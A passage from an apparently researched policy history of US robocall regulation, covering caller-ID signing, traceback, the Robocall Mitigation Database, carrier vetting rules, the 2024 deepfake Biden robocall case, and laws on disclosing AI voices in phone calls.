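In 2022 the FCC found that the system was effective as designed, but that its benefits depended on phone companies using it properly. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade groups whose members compete with the largest carriers, pointed out that the agency had judged the system by whether it authenticated caller IDs, not by whether illegal calls had fallen. That is a fair test of the technology but a poor measure of how much the public benefited. Commissioner Olivia Trusty (2026) acknowledged that after roughly five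 years phone companies were still following the standards inconsistently and the results were uneven.

Call volumes give little sign that signing has worked. Robocalls of all kinds reached 5.5 billion in October 2022, more than a year after the largest companies had to start signing. In 2025, Americans received an average of 2.56 billion scam and telemarketing robocalls a month, the most since 2019, according to consumer group figures that Altwlkany and colleagues cite.

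Complaints to the FCC about misleading caller ID more directly reflect what signing was meant to change. They fell faster than other kinds of complaint after 2019, but about two-fifths of the drop between 2019 and 2024 came in 2020, before signing was required. Signing may have discouraged robocallers from using false numbers while leaving them free to rent real ones, which would fit both the complaints and the call volumes.

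Altwlkany and colleagues, who work for the communications company Infobip, also compared the United States with other countries. Infobip gave them about 12,000 US phone numbers and 102,000 from elsewhere, which they neither advertised nor used to make calls. They logged incoming calls between June 2025 and February 2026, with some breaks. The US numbers received an average of about 693 calls each, 163 times the average of 4.25 for the foreign numbers.

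They conclude that signing has "frankly, not been effective". Their comparison cannot establish this, because they had no figures from before signing began and did not compare countries that require signing with those that don't. They base the conclusion on earlier American research, which found that robocallers had adapted to the system. Their data do show that, after five years of compulsory signing, the United States gets far more unwanted calls than the other countries in the sample.

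Italy has taken a simpler approach that requires no signatures. Since November 2025, its phone companies have rejected calls from abroad that display Italian numbers, about 7.5 million a day. This would not stop a robocaller who puts calls on the network inside the country.

### Getting signatures past old equipment

Since July 2021 there has been a standard for out-of-band signing, which sends the token separately from the call. Before passing a call to an older network, a phone company copies the token to a database. The database files it under the two phone numbers and sends copies to all the other such databases in the country. When the call reaches an IP network again, the company there looks up the two numbers, retrieves the token and reattaches it to the call.

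Phone companies have been slow to adopt this, and it creates a privacy problem. The tokens are not encrypted, so each database would hold a readable record of who called whom and when. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* reports that any company with a valid certificate could ask for the tokens of calls it had not handled. The paper proposes a replacement called Sidecar, which encrypts each record so that only companies on the call's path can find and read it. In the paper's tests, a prototype added a fraction of a second to call setup time.

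The alternative is to replace the old networks. An engineer who helped develop SIP argues in TransUnion's *From the Trenches* that this would be very difficult even over several decades, because thousands of carriers still have old equipment. TransUnion sells an out-of-band product, but the slow progress so far supports the engineer's view. INCOMPAS and CCA want the FCC to promote direct IP connections between phone companies, which would remove some of the old links.

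In 2025 the FCC proposed rules for authenticating calls on non-IP networks, while continuing to encourage companies to upgrade to IP. ATIS, which wrote standards for these networks, warned the FCC not to make the standards compulsory without first checking for itself that they were suitable.

In May 2026 the FCC also proposed to end the remaining exemptions for IP networks and to ban phone companies from accepting unsigned IP calls. The ban would not apply to older, non-IP networks, so it could drive robocallers towards them. Partly for this reason, the FCC wants each phone company to find out whether the companies that send it calls use non-IP equipment.

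Wang and colleagues propose verifying caller ID without certificates. Their system is modelled on a careful person who hangs up on a suspicious call from a bank and rings the bank's number. The receiving phone automatically calls back the displayed number and passes it a code, which the caller's phone returns as keypad tones to prove it received the code. They built working versions for landline, mobile and internet phones. The system works across old and new networks, but both phones need the software, and a doctor calling from home under the surgery's number would fail the test unless the surgery's phone system could respond.

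### The plan to police the grades

The May 2026 proposal on attestation is mostly about how a company may verify a customer's right to a number. The FCC would write the A, B and C definitions into its own rules. A company could give an A if it had itself assigned the number to the customer. It could also accept a delegate certificate, a digital document in which the company that assigned a number confirms that a reseller may use it. The FCC asks whether ordinary businesses should also be able to use these certificates. If so, a warranty firm that rents numbers from one company and places its calls through another could use a certificate to prove its right to the numbers and get an A.

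A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers would no longer be enough. Lingo had accepted such a promise before it signed the false Biden calls. When a reseller is involved, the company that deals directly with the caller would have to choose the grade.

The proposal would also ban companies from deliberately grading calls too high or too low. The phone company ZipDX told the FCC that some companies raise a grade to make calls look trustworthy and others lower it to attract less scrutiny. The ban would also cover selling better grades and threatening customers with worse ones, though the FCC does not know how often this happens.

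STI-GA would have to investigate applicants' owners, addresses and past trouble with regulators before issuing credentials. It would also have to collect information from the group that traces suspect calls and from call analytics companies, and act on tips even without a formal complaint. The FCC asks whether ten business days would be enough to review the evidence, and whether STI-GA should suspend a company immediately in the worst cases.

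Clearer definitions should help honest companies that have been guessing. They will have less effect on a company that knowingly gives robocallers an A, because it will still earn money from their calls. Taking away its certificate is a stronger threat, especially if other companies can no longer accept unsigned calls from it. The number of companies involved may be manageable, since 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in a sample that ZipDX analysed.

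A robocaller could still rent real numbers from a company that follows every attestation rule, and its calls would correctly receive an A attestation. The advantage over a false number is that the company has a customer record for the caller, but that record is useful only if the company checked who the customer was.

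## 2015 to 2026: Making phone companies answer for the calls they carry

A robocaller can disappear, but the phone companies that carry its calls have more to lose, because they can't do business unless other phone companies accept their calls. Since 2015 the industry has traced suspect calls back to these companies, and the FCC has gradually made them responsible for the calls they carry.

### Following a call back to its source

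USTelecom set up the Industry Traceback Group in 2015, and hundreds of phone companies now take part. The TRACED Act required the FCC to register a single group to coordinate call tracing. A rival that wants the job must file a letter of intent, but the existing group does not have to (FCC, 2026).

The group traces only some calls. It starts when complaints, reports from phone companies or the police, or unusual calling patterns suggest a large illegal campaign, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose several people in Ohio complain about a recorded home warranty offer. The group enters the details of one call in an online portal and contacts the terminating provider. That company looks up who handed it the call and enters the name. The group then asks the named company who handed it the call, and continues until it reaches the originating provider or a dead end.

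The originating provider must then investigate its customer. If the customer broke the law, the provider has to stop the calls, for example by closing the account.

Phone companies must cooperate with each request within 24 hours. If every company took the full day, tracing a call through nine companies would take nine days. A caller ID signature can shorten the search if it stays attached to the call, because it identifies the company that signed it.

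A successful traceback leads to a phone company and, through its records, to a customer, which may be a reseller or a shell company. The group also keeps finding companies it has never dealt with before, about five a week in 2024.

In early 2025, Commsrisk asked why the FCC had not published the cases in which tracing a call led to someone being punished. The question was fair, since the government rarely collected fines from robocallers. Six months later, the FCC began using traceback records to remove phone companies from the network.

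### The register that can cut a company off

The FCC opened the Robocall Mitigation Database in 2021. To be listed, a phone company must state whether it signs caller IDs and describe how it prevents illegal robocalls, including how it checks the companies that send it traffic. Other phone companies must not accept calls from a company that isn't listed.

A company removed from the database still has its equipment and customers, but no American phone company may lawfully take its calls. This is a more practical threat than a fine, since nobody has to sue the company or find its money. Phone companies cannot shut out a suspect provider individually, because if one refuses its calls, the provider can route them through a competitor.

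The weakness is that companies write their own entries. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 of them to correct deficient filings or explain why they should stay listed. In early August 2025 it removed 185 companies that had each appeared in at least one traceback as the originating provider, the gateway provider or a company that failed to respond. Later that month it removed more than 1,200 others.

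The database still had filings from 10,872 providers in April 2026, according to the FCC. If no other companies had joined or left since August, that month's removals would have cut about one in nine of the companies listed.

The removals had no obvious effect on complaints. The FTC received about 174,000 robocall complaints in September 2025, the month after the removals, compared with 104,000 in October 2024. That was the highest monthly total of the fiscal year. One month is too short a period to judge by, and complaints might have risen further without the removals. But the removals may have stopped few illegal calls, because the FCC's warnings in December had been about deficient filings and many of the 1,200 companies may have carried few such calls.

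Some removed companies also tried to return. The quick refilings that made STI-GA cautious about revoking credentials may have come partly from honest companies correcting their paperwork. It is harder to tell how many removed companies came back under new names, because the public cannot easily compare their old filings with new ones. In November 2026, 49 attorneys general asked the FCC to publish removed companies' filings and make it harder for bad companies to "enter or reenter" the database, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

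The FCC has tried to deal with companies that change their names by identifying whole groups. In May 2024 it classified a network of people and companies that it calls "Royal Tiger" as a threat to consumers, so that phone companies and foreign regulators could recognise its members. It added a second group, "Green Mirage", in January 2025 over a mortgage relief scam.

Removal can also be slow. In August 2025, a coalition of attorneys general sent warning letters to 37 small phone companies, accusing them of ignoring basic FCC rules. About 14 months passed before the FCC ordered six of those companies to fix their failings or face removal. The attorneys general have since begun investigating four of the country's largest intermediate providers. Those investigations may matter more because small companies depend on larger ones to deliver their calls.

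### When a phone company is liable

Phone companies traditionally had to carry calls for anyone who paid, and the FCC long discouraged them from blocking any. In return, the law largely protected them from liability for what their customers said or sold. Under a test the FCC adopted in 1992 for junk faxes, a carrier was liable only if it was closely involved in the illegal activity, or knew about it and failed to act.

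In 2017 the FCC began to relax its position on blocking by letting phone companies block calls from numbers that no one should be calling from, such as a bank's incoming-only helpline or an unassigned number. Since December 2025, phone companies have had to block these calls.

The FTC's own test comes from the Telemarketing Sales Rule. A company breaks the rule if it gives "substantial assistance or support" to a telemarketer while it knows, or "consciously avoids knowing", that the telemarketer is breaking certain parts of the rule. Traditional phone companies are mostly outside the FTC's authority, but the agency has used this test against VoIP companies.

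Tracebacks are useful evidence in these cases. A company can plausibly claim it didn't notice one bad customer among thousands, but the claim gets weaker each time the tracing group tells the company about another illegal call.

In May 2023, 49 attorneys general sued Avid Telecom, a VoIP company in Arizona, along with its owner and a vice president. They alleged that the company had carried more than 7.5 billion calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry, and that the tracing group had notified it of suspect calls at least 329 times. Suing the two individuals made it harder for them to escape liability by closing the company.

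The Justice Department brought a similar case against XCast Labs, a VoIP company in Los Angeles. The settlement included a $10 million penalty, which the government suspended because XCast could not pay. It also required XCast to screen its customers and stop serving those that broke telemarketing law. For a small company with little money, these conditions probably matter more than the penalty.

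The FCC can enforce its vetting rules without proving what a company knew. The know-your-customer rule requires an originating provider to take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop its customers from making illegal calls, which includes knowing who they are. The know-your-upstream-provider rule requires every phone company to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that its upstream providers, the companies sending it calls, are not using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic.

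Neither rule specifies what a company has to check. This lets a rural phone company and a wholesale VoIP firm use different methods, but it also makes a violation hard to prove. A company that asked a new customer for a name and an e-mail address could argue that it had done what seemed reasonable.

### Why companies keep carrying the calls

A small number of phone companies appear to account for most illegal calls. In the ZipDX sample, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls, and 45 accounted for 90%. Those 45 are fewer than one in 200 of the companies in the database, and a regulator could investigate them individually. The sample may not represent all illegal calls, and a large carrier could appear on the list partly because of its size.

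Phone companies often know which other providers are sources of scam calls. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that companies downstream of a provider called SK Teleco had learned from repeated tracebacks that it was one. Those companies continued to carry its traffic.

The most likely reason is money. Numeracle, which sells caller verification, told the FCC that originating carriers "are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Numeracle would benefit if the FCC took verification away from those carriers, but its description of how they earn money is accurate. The FCC now believes that some companies don't make even basic checks because they want the revenue.

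Suppose a wholesale carrier receives $10,000 a month from a suspect provider. If it cuts the provider off, it is certain to lose that income, and a competitor will probably carry the same calls. If it doesn't, it runs only a small risk of a penalty. Even a carrier that dislikes robocalls may conclude that refusing them would achieve nothing. But if every carrier has to refuse the same traffic, none can profit from being less careful than the others.

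### What happened when everyone had to refuse

In July 2022, the FCC ordered American phone companies to stop carrying the Sumco group's calls. FCC Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel later reported a 99% drop in car-warranty robocalls.

The order was a kind of natural experiment, because it applied to one group at a known time. In early 2021 that group was making about 1.7 billion calls a month, so if the order reduced robocalls generally, the total should have fallen noticeably. But in October 2022, three months after the order, Americans received 5.5 billion robocalls of all kinds. That was more than they received in April 2026.

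That October total is an imperfect comparison because it includes wanted calls, and political campaigns were calling voters before the midterm elections. The group may also have been making fewer calls by mid-2022 than it had the year before. Still, the total gives no sign of a large, lasting reduction.

Complaints to the FTC don't settle the matter either. People filed 3.4 million robocall complaints in fiscal 2021 and 1.8 million in fiscal 2022. Fiscal 2022 ended about ten weeks after the order, so most of that drop must have come before the FCC acted. Complaints fell by another 0.7 million in fiscal 2023, and the order may have contributed.

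The warranty calls seem to have stayed rare. In fiscal 2025 the FTC received about 21,000 complaints about warranties and protection plans, making them the sixth most reported topic. Calls offering to reduce people's debts ranked first, with more than 440,000 complaints.

Debt calls are the best candidate for a pitch that replaced warranty calls, but they surged two to three years after the warranty order, too late for a direct switch. According to the FTC, complaints about debt calls rose by more than 85% in fiscal 2024, when they were the third most common topic. Debt complaints then more than doubled in fiscal 2025, and that growth made up over half of the year's increase in all complaints. Nothing in the figures connects the debt calls to the warranty group, but they do show that another pitch could grow quickly while warranty calls remained rare.

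The order probably stopped the warranty calls, since a 99% drop is hard to explain any other way. The FCC had already identified the group making them and the phone companies it used. Other callers, using other phone companies, could continue, so the total number of robocalls could still recover. The Congressional Research Service reports that robocalls often decrease after a major scam ends, then rebound as callers find ways around the new measures.

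### The vetting rules proposed in 2026

The FCC's April 2026 proposal would make originating providers collect and verify specific details about their customers, keep the records, and recheck them later. The May proposal is much stricter and covers the companies that send calls to those providers.

Before signing or renewing a contract with an upstream provider, a phone company would have to collect:

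- its legal name, and any other names it has used in the past three years
- a real place of business, which could not be a mailbox, a virtual office or the location of a rented server
- its bank and payment details
- the names and addresses of everyone who owns at least 10% of it
- copies of government-issued identification for its owners and managers
- any criminal or regulatory investigations of the company or its leaders in the past five years

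The phone company would then have to verify the information, monitor the calls and act on what it found. It would also have to repeat the checks whenever it received evidence against the provider. Companies would have a year to prepare after the FCC published the final rules, and another six months to check the providers they already served.

The list seems aimed at businesses like the car-warranty group's, with rented servers, borrowed names and owners already under court orders. Questions about former names and past investigations should also make it harder for a removed company to start again. But a provider that could not supply an item would be allowed to explain why, so the list's effect would depend heavily on whether providers made excuses for customers who paid them.

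The FCC also wants to remove the words "high volume" from the existing upstream rule. Phone companies would then have to take effective measures against all illegal calls, and could no longer argue in their defense that the volume was low.

Attorneys general have largely supported these plans. *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a coalition urged the FCC to make phone companies vet their business partners better, so that they could not ignore robocalls. The coalition's November comments concerned a separate proposal to tighten the database. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the 49 attorneys general want the FCC to check each filing before a company can send any calls. They also want each company to prove that it is solvent, and to warn its customers if the FCC orders its removal from the database.

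Proof of solvency would address the problem in the XCast case, where a company could help place billions of calls and then be unable to pay the penalty. Two bills in Congress would go further by providing for bonds. A bond is a sum, guaranteed by an insurer, that the company forfeits if it breaks the rules. The Senate bill would make every phone company post a $100,000 bond before carrying calls. The House bill would let the FCC require a bond of up to that amount if it decided one was necessary. As of May 2026, Congress had not held any hearings on robocalls that session.

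A bond would give an insurer a financial reason to investigate a phone company before it opened, and to charge risky companies more. But $100,000 is a small sum in this business. A phone company carrying calls for an operation as large as the car-warranty group's would earn that much in a week if it made a tenth of a cent on each answered call and people answered a quarter of the calls.

### What small carriers and privacy advocates could lose

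A large phone company could easily afford a bond, but the Congressional Research Service warns that the cost could burden small ones or use up money they need for signing caller IDs. This worry is reasonable for companies with a few thousand rural customers, though the burden depends on the insurer's price. If a careful company paid 5% of the bond's value each year, it would spend $5,000, or $2.50 per customer if it had 2,000 customers. The House bill's more flexible version would also let the FCC exempt companies with a long, clean record.

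The vetting rules raise a similar problem, because a small company has fewer staff to check documents. The FCC responds that each company takes calls directly from only a few others. The database listed about 10,900 providers in April 2026, while there were 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024. Checking providers is therefore much less work than checking every customer as thoroughly.

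It is also less intrusive. Most phone company owners can expect to identify themselves to the companies they do business with, but an ordinary customer may have good reasons to keep an address or identity document out of a phone company's files, for example when hiding from a violent partner. Phone companies also do not always keep their data safe. In 2024, Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into systems at AT&T and Verizon (Hawkins 2026, *The Latest FCC Ban Is Going After Scam Callers*).

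The FCC acknowledged in its May notice that rules against illegal calls could create new risks if companies had to collect and share sensitive data without safeguards, and it promised to avoid this. One way to reduce the risk would be to apply the strictest checks only to customers who want to make thousands of calls at once, since robocallers need that capacity and households don't. Companies could also delete copies of documents after checking them and keep only the details an investigator would need.

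### Who may hold American phone numbers

Robocallers can rent real phone numbers instead of faking caller IDs, so the FCC has also tightened the rules on who can get numbers. In 2015 it began letting VoIP companies get them directly from the national administrator instead of through a traditional carrier. The FCC's *Numbering Policies for Modern Communications* later found that the growing number of VoIP companies had made the network more vulnerable.

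Since August 2024, companies applying for direct access to phone numbers have had to make extra promises about robocalls and disclose more about themselves. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) extended these requirements to companies that already had direct access. They must certify, among other things, that they will not knowingly use their numbers to help illegal robocallers, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Imposes New Requirements on VoIP Service Providers with Direct Access*. A dishonest company can still sign, but a false certification gives the FCC another reason to take its numbers away.

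On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese phone companies, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, from direct access to American numbers. The ban also covers VoIP companies that use equipment from manufacturers on the agency's national security list, such as Huawei and ZTE. Three days later, China's Ministry of Commerce called on the United States to reverse the decision and threatened countermeasures.

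*FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) describes the vote as an escalation against both robocalls and Chinese cyber espionage. The espionage argument is stronger. Hawkins points out that scam calls are a somewhat different problem from the security of phone equipment. Most of the robocallers in the FCC's large cases got their numbers and connections from small VoIP companies, many of them American. Firms banned from direct access can also still get numbers the older way, through another carrier, unless that carrier checks who will use them.

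### Making carriers share the losses

American rules punish phone companies for carrying illegal calls, but generally do not make them repay the victims. Singapore and Australia have moved towards requiring repayment.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024 and covers certain phishing scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up bank details. If the bank failed in its duties, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The phone companies' duties concern scam texts, so the framework would not help someone who lost money in a voice call.

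Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, is broader. It lets the government require banks, phone companies and online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. A victim can seek compensation from a company that failed to take these steps, and the largest fines exceed A$50 million.

A duty to repay victims could make robocall traffic unprofitable for a carrier even if few calls succeed. On the figures in the first part of this history, a carrier would earn at most about $230 from half a million robocalls. If one of those calls cheated someone out of $1,200, the median reported loss in 2021, bearing just a fifth of that loss would wipe out the carrier's revenue from all of them. The carrier would then have a reason to refuse the traffic without waiting for a regulator to act.

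Proving which company was at fault is difficult. A bank transfer leaves a record at both ends, while a scam call may have passed through nine phone companies, and the victim would need a traceback to find them. Carriers might also respond by blocking calls from small businesses whose calling patterns looked unusual.

### Complaints and calls since 2020

The FTC's complaint figures show a large improvement, followed by a setback. Its fiscal years end on September 30.

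| Fiscal year | All unwanted-call complaints | Complaints about robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 million | 3.43 million |
| 2022 | 3.05 million | 1.84 million |
| 2023 | 2.12 million | 1.16 million |
| 2024 | 2.09 million | 1.10 million |
| 2025 | 2.62 million | 1.60 million |

Total complaints fell by 48% over the period, but about four-fifths of that net decline came in the first year. In late 2024 Sam Levine, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the strategy of pursuing "upstream players" was "showing clear signs of success", but robocall complaints rose by 46% over the following year.

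Complaints to the FCC have fallen further. They peaked at over 230,000 in 2018 and had fallen by more than 77% by 2025, according to House testimony from the head of the Industry Traceback Group (Bercu, 2025). The FCC's own annual totals, which count some complaints more than once, fell 52% between 2018 and 2024.

The number of calls has not fallen nearly as much. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, only about a fifth fewer per day than in February 2019. When the FTC announced that "unwanted calls" were about 48% lower than in 2021, it was reporting a drop in complaints.

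Part of the gap comes from what each measure counts. The monthly estimate of calls includes pharmacy reminders and school messages as well as fraud, so illegal calls could fall while the total stayed level. Bercu cites estimates from YouMail, the call-blocking company, that scam robocalls were about 50% lower in 2025 than at their peak in March 2021.

But consumer groups found that scam and telemarketing robocalls combined were at their highest since 2019. If both figures are right, telemarketing robocalls have probably increased a great deal. Some callers may have switched from outright fraud, such as posing as the tax authorities, to dubious sales pitches, such as debt reduction. The line between scams and telemarketing is also a matter of judgement, since an offer to reduce someone's debts might be a real service, an overpriced one or a scam.

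The number of complaints also depends on how people behave. When a phone labels a call "spam likely", its owner can ignore the call without hearing the pitch, and so has less to complain about even though the call was made. Other people have stopped reporting calls because reporting them doesn't seem to help.

Very few robocalls lead to a complaint. At the April 2026 rate, Americans would receive about 50 billion robocalls a year, or about 31,000 for each of the 1.6 million robocall complaints in fiscal 2025. A small change in people's willingness to complain could therefore greatly change the number of complaints, even if the number of calls stayed the same.

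## 2024 to 2026: AI voices come under telephone law

The robocallers who received the FCC's largest fines hid behind shell companies in several countries. The best-known AI robocall came from an American political consultant who used ordinary American companies, and investigators identified the consultant within three weeks.

### The false Biden call

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in the general election.

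The consultant, Steve Kramer, had worked on campaigns for decades. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), Kramer e-mailed a script to a street magician he knew at 8:57 on the morning before the calls. The magician used software from the voice company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions of the recording by 10:13. Kramer's father paid $150 for them.

Kramer took more care with the caller ID, which showed the mobile number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer had found the number in public election filings, and told investigators that people in New Hampshire were more likely to answer a local number. The recording also gave it as the number to call to stop future calls. By about 8 p.m. the former chair had received 11 calls from strangers.

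Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls in about an hour, using equipment from its sister company, Life Corporation. Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of them on the phone network and gave each one an A attestation, vouching that the caller had the right to use the number.

Lingo had no evidence for that. The FCC's notice proposing a fine, *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), traces the A grade to a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had ticked a box promising to identify its own customers and make sure they were entitled to their numbers. Lingo first told the FCC that its equipment had given the calls an A "inadvertently", then defended the grade by pointing to its contract with Life.

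### How investigators found Kramer

A traceback relies on the phone companies' own records, so a false number doesn't stop it, although Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the call because the number was false. By January 31 the industry's tracing group had identified Lingo and Life. On February 7, 17 days after the calls, Life answered an FCC subpoena and named Kramer as the client. The magician didn't go public until February 23, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

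Tracing worked quickly because Kramer had made little effort to hide from the companies involved, which had e-mails from Kramer containing the recording, the list of voters and the number to display. American authorities could also subpoena those companies. Because the calls made national news, federal and state investigators started work at once, but they could not do that for every small robocall campaign. The case shows that existing methods can find a caller who lives in the country and deals openly with established firms. A caller who had used a false name or a foreign company that ignored the FCC would have been much harder to find.

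### Who paid

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It checked 3,000 of the calls, set a base fine of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because Kramer had acted deliberately and caused serious harm. The fine averages $626 a call across all 9,581 calls, more than 10,000 times the rate in the car-warranty case.

The FCC fined Kramer for displaying a false number, not for using a fake voice. Inside Global Tech's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for AI-based deepfake robocalls* (2024) points out that the agency did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the 1991 Act. If Kramer had displayed a genuine number, the FCC would have had to bring a different case.

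Kramer never formally answered the FCC's charges, and the agency has referred the unpaid fine, among others, to the Justice Department. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate. A jury acquitted Kramer of all charges in June 2025. Kramer then told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

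Lingo did pay, settling for $1 million in August 2024 after the FCC had proposed a $2 million fine. In its 2024 consent decree with the FCC, Lingo admitted that it had taken no further steps to check whether Life's customers could use the number. It also agreed to appoint a compliance officer and follow stricter procedures. The FCC had already told all American phone companies that they could block all of Lingo's calls if Lingo didn't act within 48 hours. Blocking could have put Lingo out of business, whereas Kramer could ignore his fine.

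### The ruling that AI voices are "artificial"

On February 2, 2024, the FCC voted unanimously that the 1991 Act's limits on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. It reasoned that such a voice is artificial because no live person is speaking, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation*. The ruling took effect when the agency released it on February 8. Operators of AI voice agents must therefore follow the same rules on consent, identification and opt-outs as callers who play recordings.

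The FCC issued the ruling within three weeks of the Biden call, but the Act already covered that call because it was a recording. The ruling matters more for AI voice agents, which compose their replies during the call.

The Act bans using either an autodialler or an artificial voice to call a mobile phone without consent, so even one hand-dialled call in a cloned voice violates it. The Congressional Research Service states that a cloned-voice scam would not legally be a robocall without an autodialler. That may fit some definitions of "robocall", but it is misleading about what the Act prohibits.

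Since the *McLaughlin* decision in June 2025, trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's ruling, so an operator could argue that Congress was thinking of machines that talk without listening. The Senate committee had complained in 1991 that recordings could not really interact with customers. For calls to homes, the Act also refers to using the voice "to deliver a message", a phrase that fits a conversation poorly.

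These arguments will probably fail. The ban on calls to mobile phones does not mention delivering a message, and "artificial" naturally describes a voice made by software. Regulators had also applied the restriction to soundboards, which let a worker answer people by playing recorded clips, so a call could be interactive and still need consent.

### A disclosure rule that stalled

In August 2024 the FCC also proposed that anyone asking for consent must state clearly that it covers AI-generated calls, and that the caller must disclose the use of AI at the start of each call.

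Consumer and privacy groups wanted a narrower rule. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) co-signed, they agreed with many other commenters that simple informational calls needed neither step. If a clinic writes an appointment reminder, the patient has no reason to care whether an actor or a computer reads it.

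The groups wanted the rule to cover interactive calls and calls that imitate a particular person, business or government agency. One of their examples was an AI debt collector that asks questions to find out how much someone can pay, then presses for immediate payment. The person might reveal more than they would to a caller they knew was a machine, or believe false statements about their legal rights. The groups also asked the FCC to exempt people with disabilities who speak through a device with an AI voice.

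This division makes sense because people would learn to ignore a warning that came with every automated reminder. The division would also spare many businesses the cost of collecting new consents from customers who already get recorded messages.

The FCC had not adopted the proposal by November 2026. The AI-specific consent requirement would now be hard to defend in court. The National Consumer Law Center argued in 2024 that the FCC's power to implement the Act let it define consent, but two months later the Eleventh Circuit rejected similar reasoning when it struck down the one-seller rule. Someone who has clearly agreed to calls with an artificial voice has arguably given all the consent the Act requires. The in-call disclosure would be easier to defend, because the Act separately requires the FCC to set standards for artificial-voice messages, including what callers must state at the beginning.

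Congress could settle the matter, but two House bills on AI robocalls were still pending in May 2026. The QUIET Act would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human. It would also double the maximum penalties for some violations in which the caller uses AI to impersonate someone in order to defraud or harm people. H.R. 334 would apply the existing standards for recorded messages to AI-generated ones, which would have to identify the caller but would not have to mention AI.

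### Which disclosure laws cover a phone call

Several states and the European Union already require some form of AI disclosure, but not all of their laws cover sales calls made by AI voice agents.

| Rule | Does it cover the call? | Who must disclose, and when |
|---|---|---|
| FCC proposal, 2024 (not adopted) | Yes | The caller, when asking for consent and at the start of the call |
| QUIET Act (pending) | Yes, if the call counts as a robocall | The caller, at the start |
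| California's bot law, 2018 | No, it covers only online communication | Whoever uses a bot to mislead people into a purchase or a vote, with no fixed time |
| California's autodialler law, as amended in 2024 | Probably only if the agent plays a recorded message | A live person, before the recording starts |
| Utah's AI law, as amended in 2025 | Yes | The seller, if the customer clearly asks; licensed professionals, at the start of high-risk conversations |
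| Maine's chatbot law, 2025 | Yes, it covers spoken conversation | The business, if a reasonable customer might think the agent was human, with no fixed time |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2, 2026 | Yes | The system's provider must design it to inform people by the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious |

In Utah, most sellers don't have to disclose that they are using AI unless someone asks, so the law helps only people who already suspect it. In Maine, a business that uses a convincingly human voice must disclose that it is AI, but could try to argue that a mention late in the call was clear enough. The EU rule places the duty on the company that supplies the AI system. This should make disclosure the default setting for all of a supplier's operators, and there may be thousands of them. A fraudster could still use freely available models to build an agent that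 doesn't disclose.

All of these rules are about disclosing identity, and none would make the agent reveal the goal its operator has set. In the United States, the FTC's older Telemarketing Sales Rule comes closer. It requires a telemarketer placing a sales call to promptly state who the seller is and that the purpose is to sell something. An agent that claims to be calling only "to inform customers" while trying to book an installation would probably break that rule, whether or not it said it was an AI. The rule does not apply to political persuasion.

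### A request to exempt political calls

On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let callers use recorded or AI voices for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) set an October 19 deadline for final replies, 15 days before the midterm elections.

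The exemption would cover all political callers. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the group proposed the same conditions that already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to landlines. A caller could call a number up to three times in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list. The group argued that the existing rules "chill important political speech", and that the FCC had already exempted some calls to mobiles about package deliveries. It also wanted to reach voters in more languages.

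The comparison with landlines is the group's best argument. Political campaigns have been able to play recordings to landlines without consent since 1992, and a different rule for mobiles is hard to explain to a voter who has only a mobile. The comparison with package deliveries is weaker, because people who order a package usually want to know when it will arrive.

In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) objected that a limit of three calls per caller means little when so many campaigns, committees and non-profits can call. If 20 groups each made all three calls, a voter would get 60 calls in a month. Callers would also have ten days to honour an opt-out, so a request made in the last week of October might not take effect until after the election.

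EPIC argued that unwanted political calls are as disruptive as other unwanted calls, and that "political calls" has no workable definition. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but Kramer's acquittal shows that such cases can be hard to prove. A consent rule lets regulators act without proving that anyone lied.

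The exemption could also face a constitutional challenge like the one that ended the exemption for collectors of government debt in 2020. A business that still needed consent for its own calls could argue that the FCC was favouring political speech.

The request was still pending on October 20, and EPIC reported no decision when it described the request on October 30. The election was then four days away, so even immediate approval would have come too late for most of the campaign.

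### What an AI conversation costs

How much a caller saves by letting an AI voice agent close the sale depends on whom the agent replaces.

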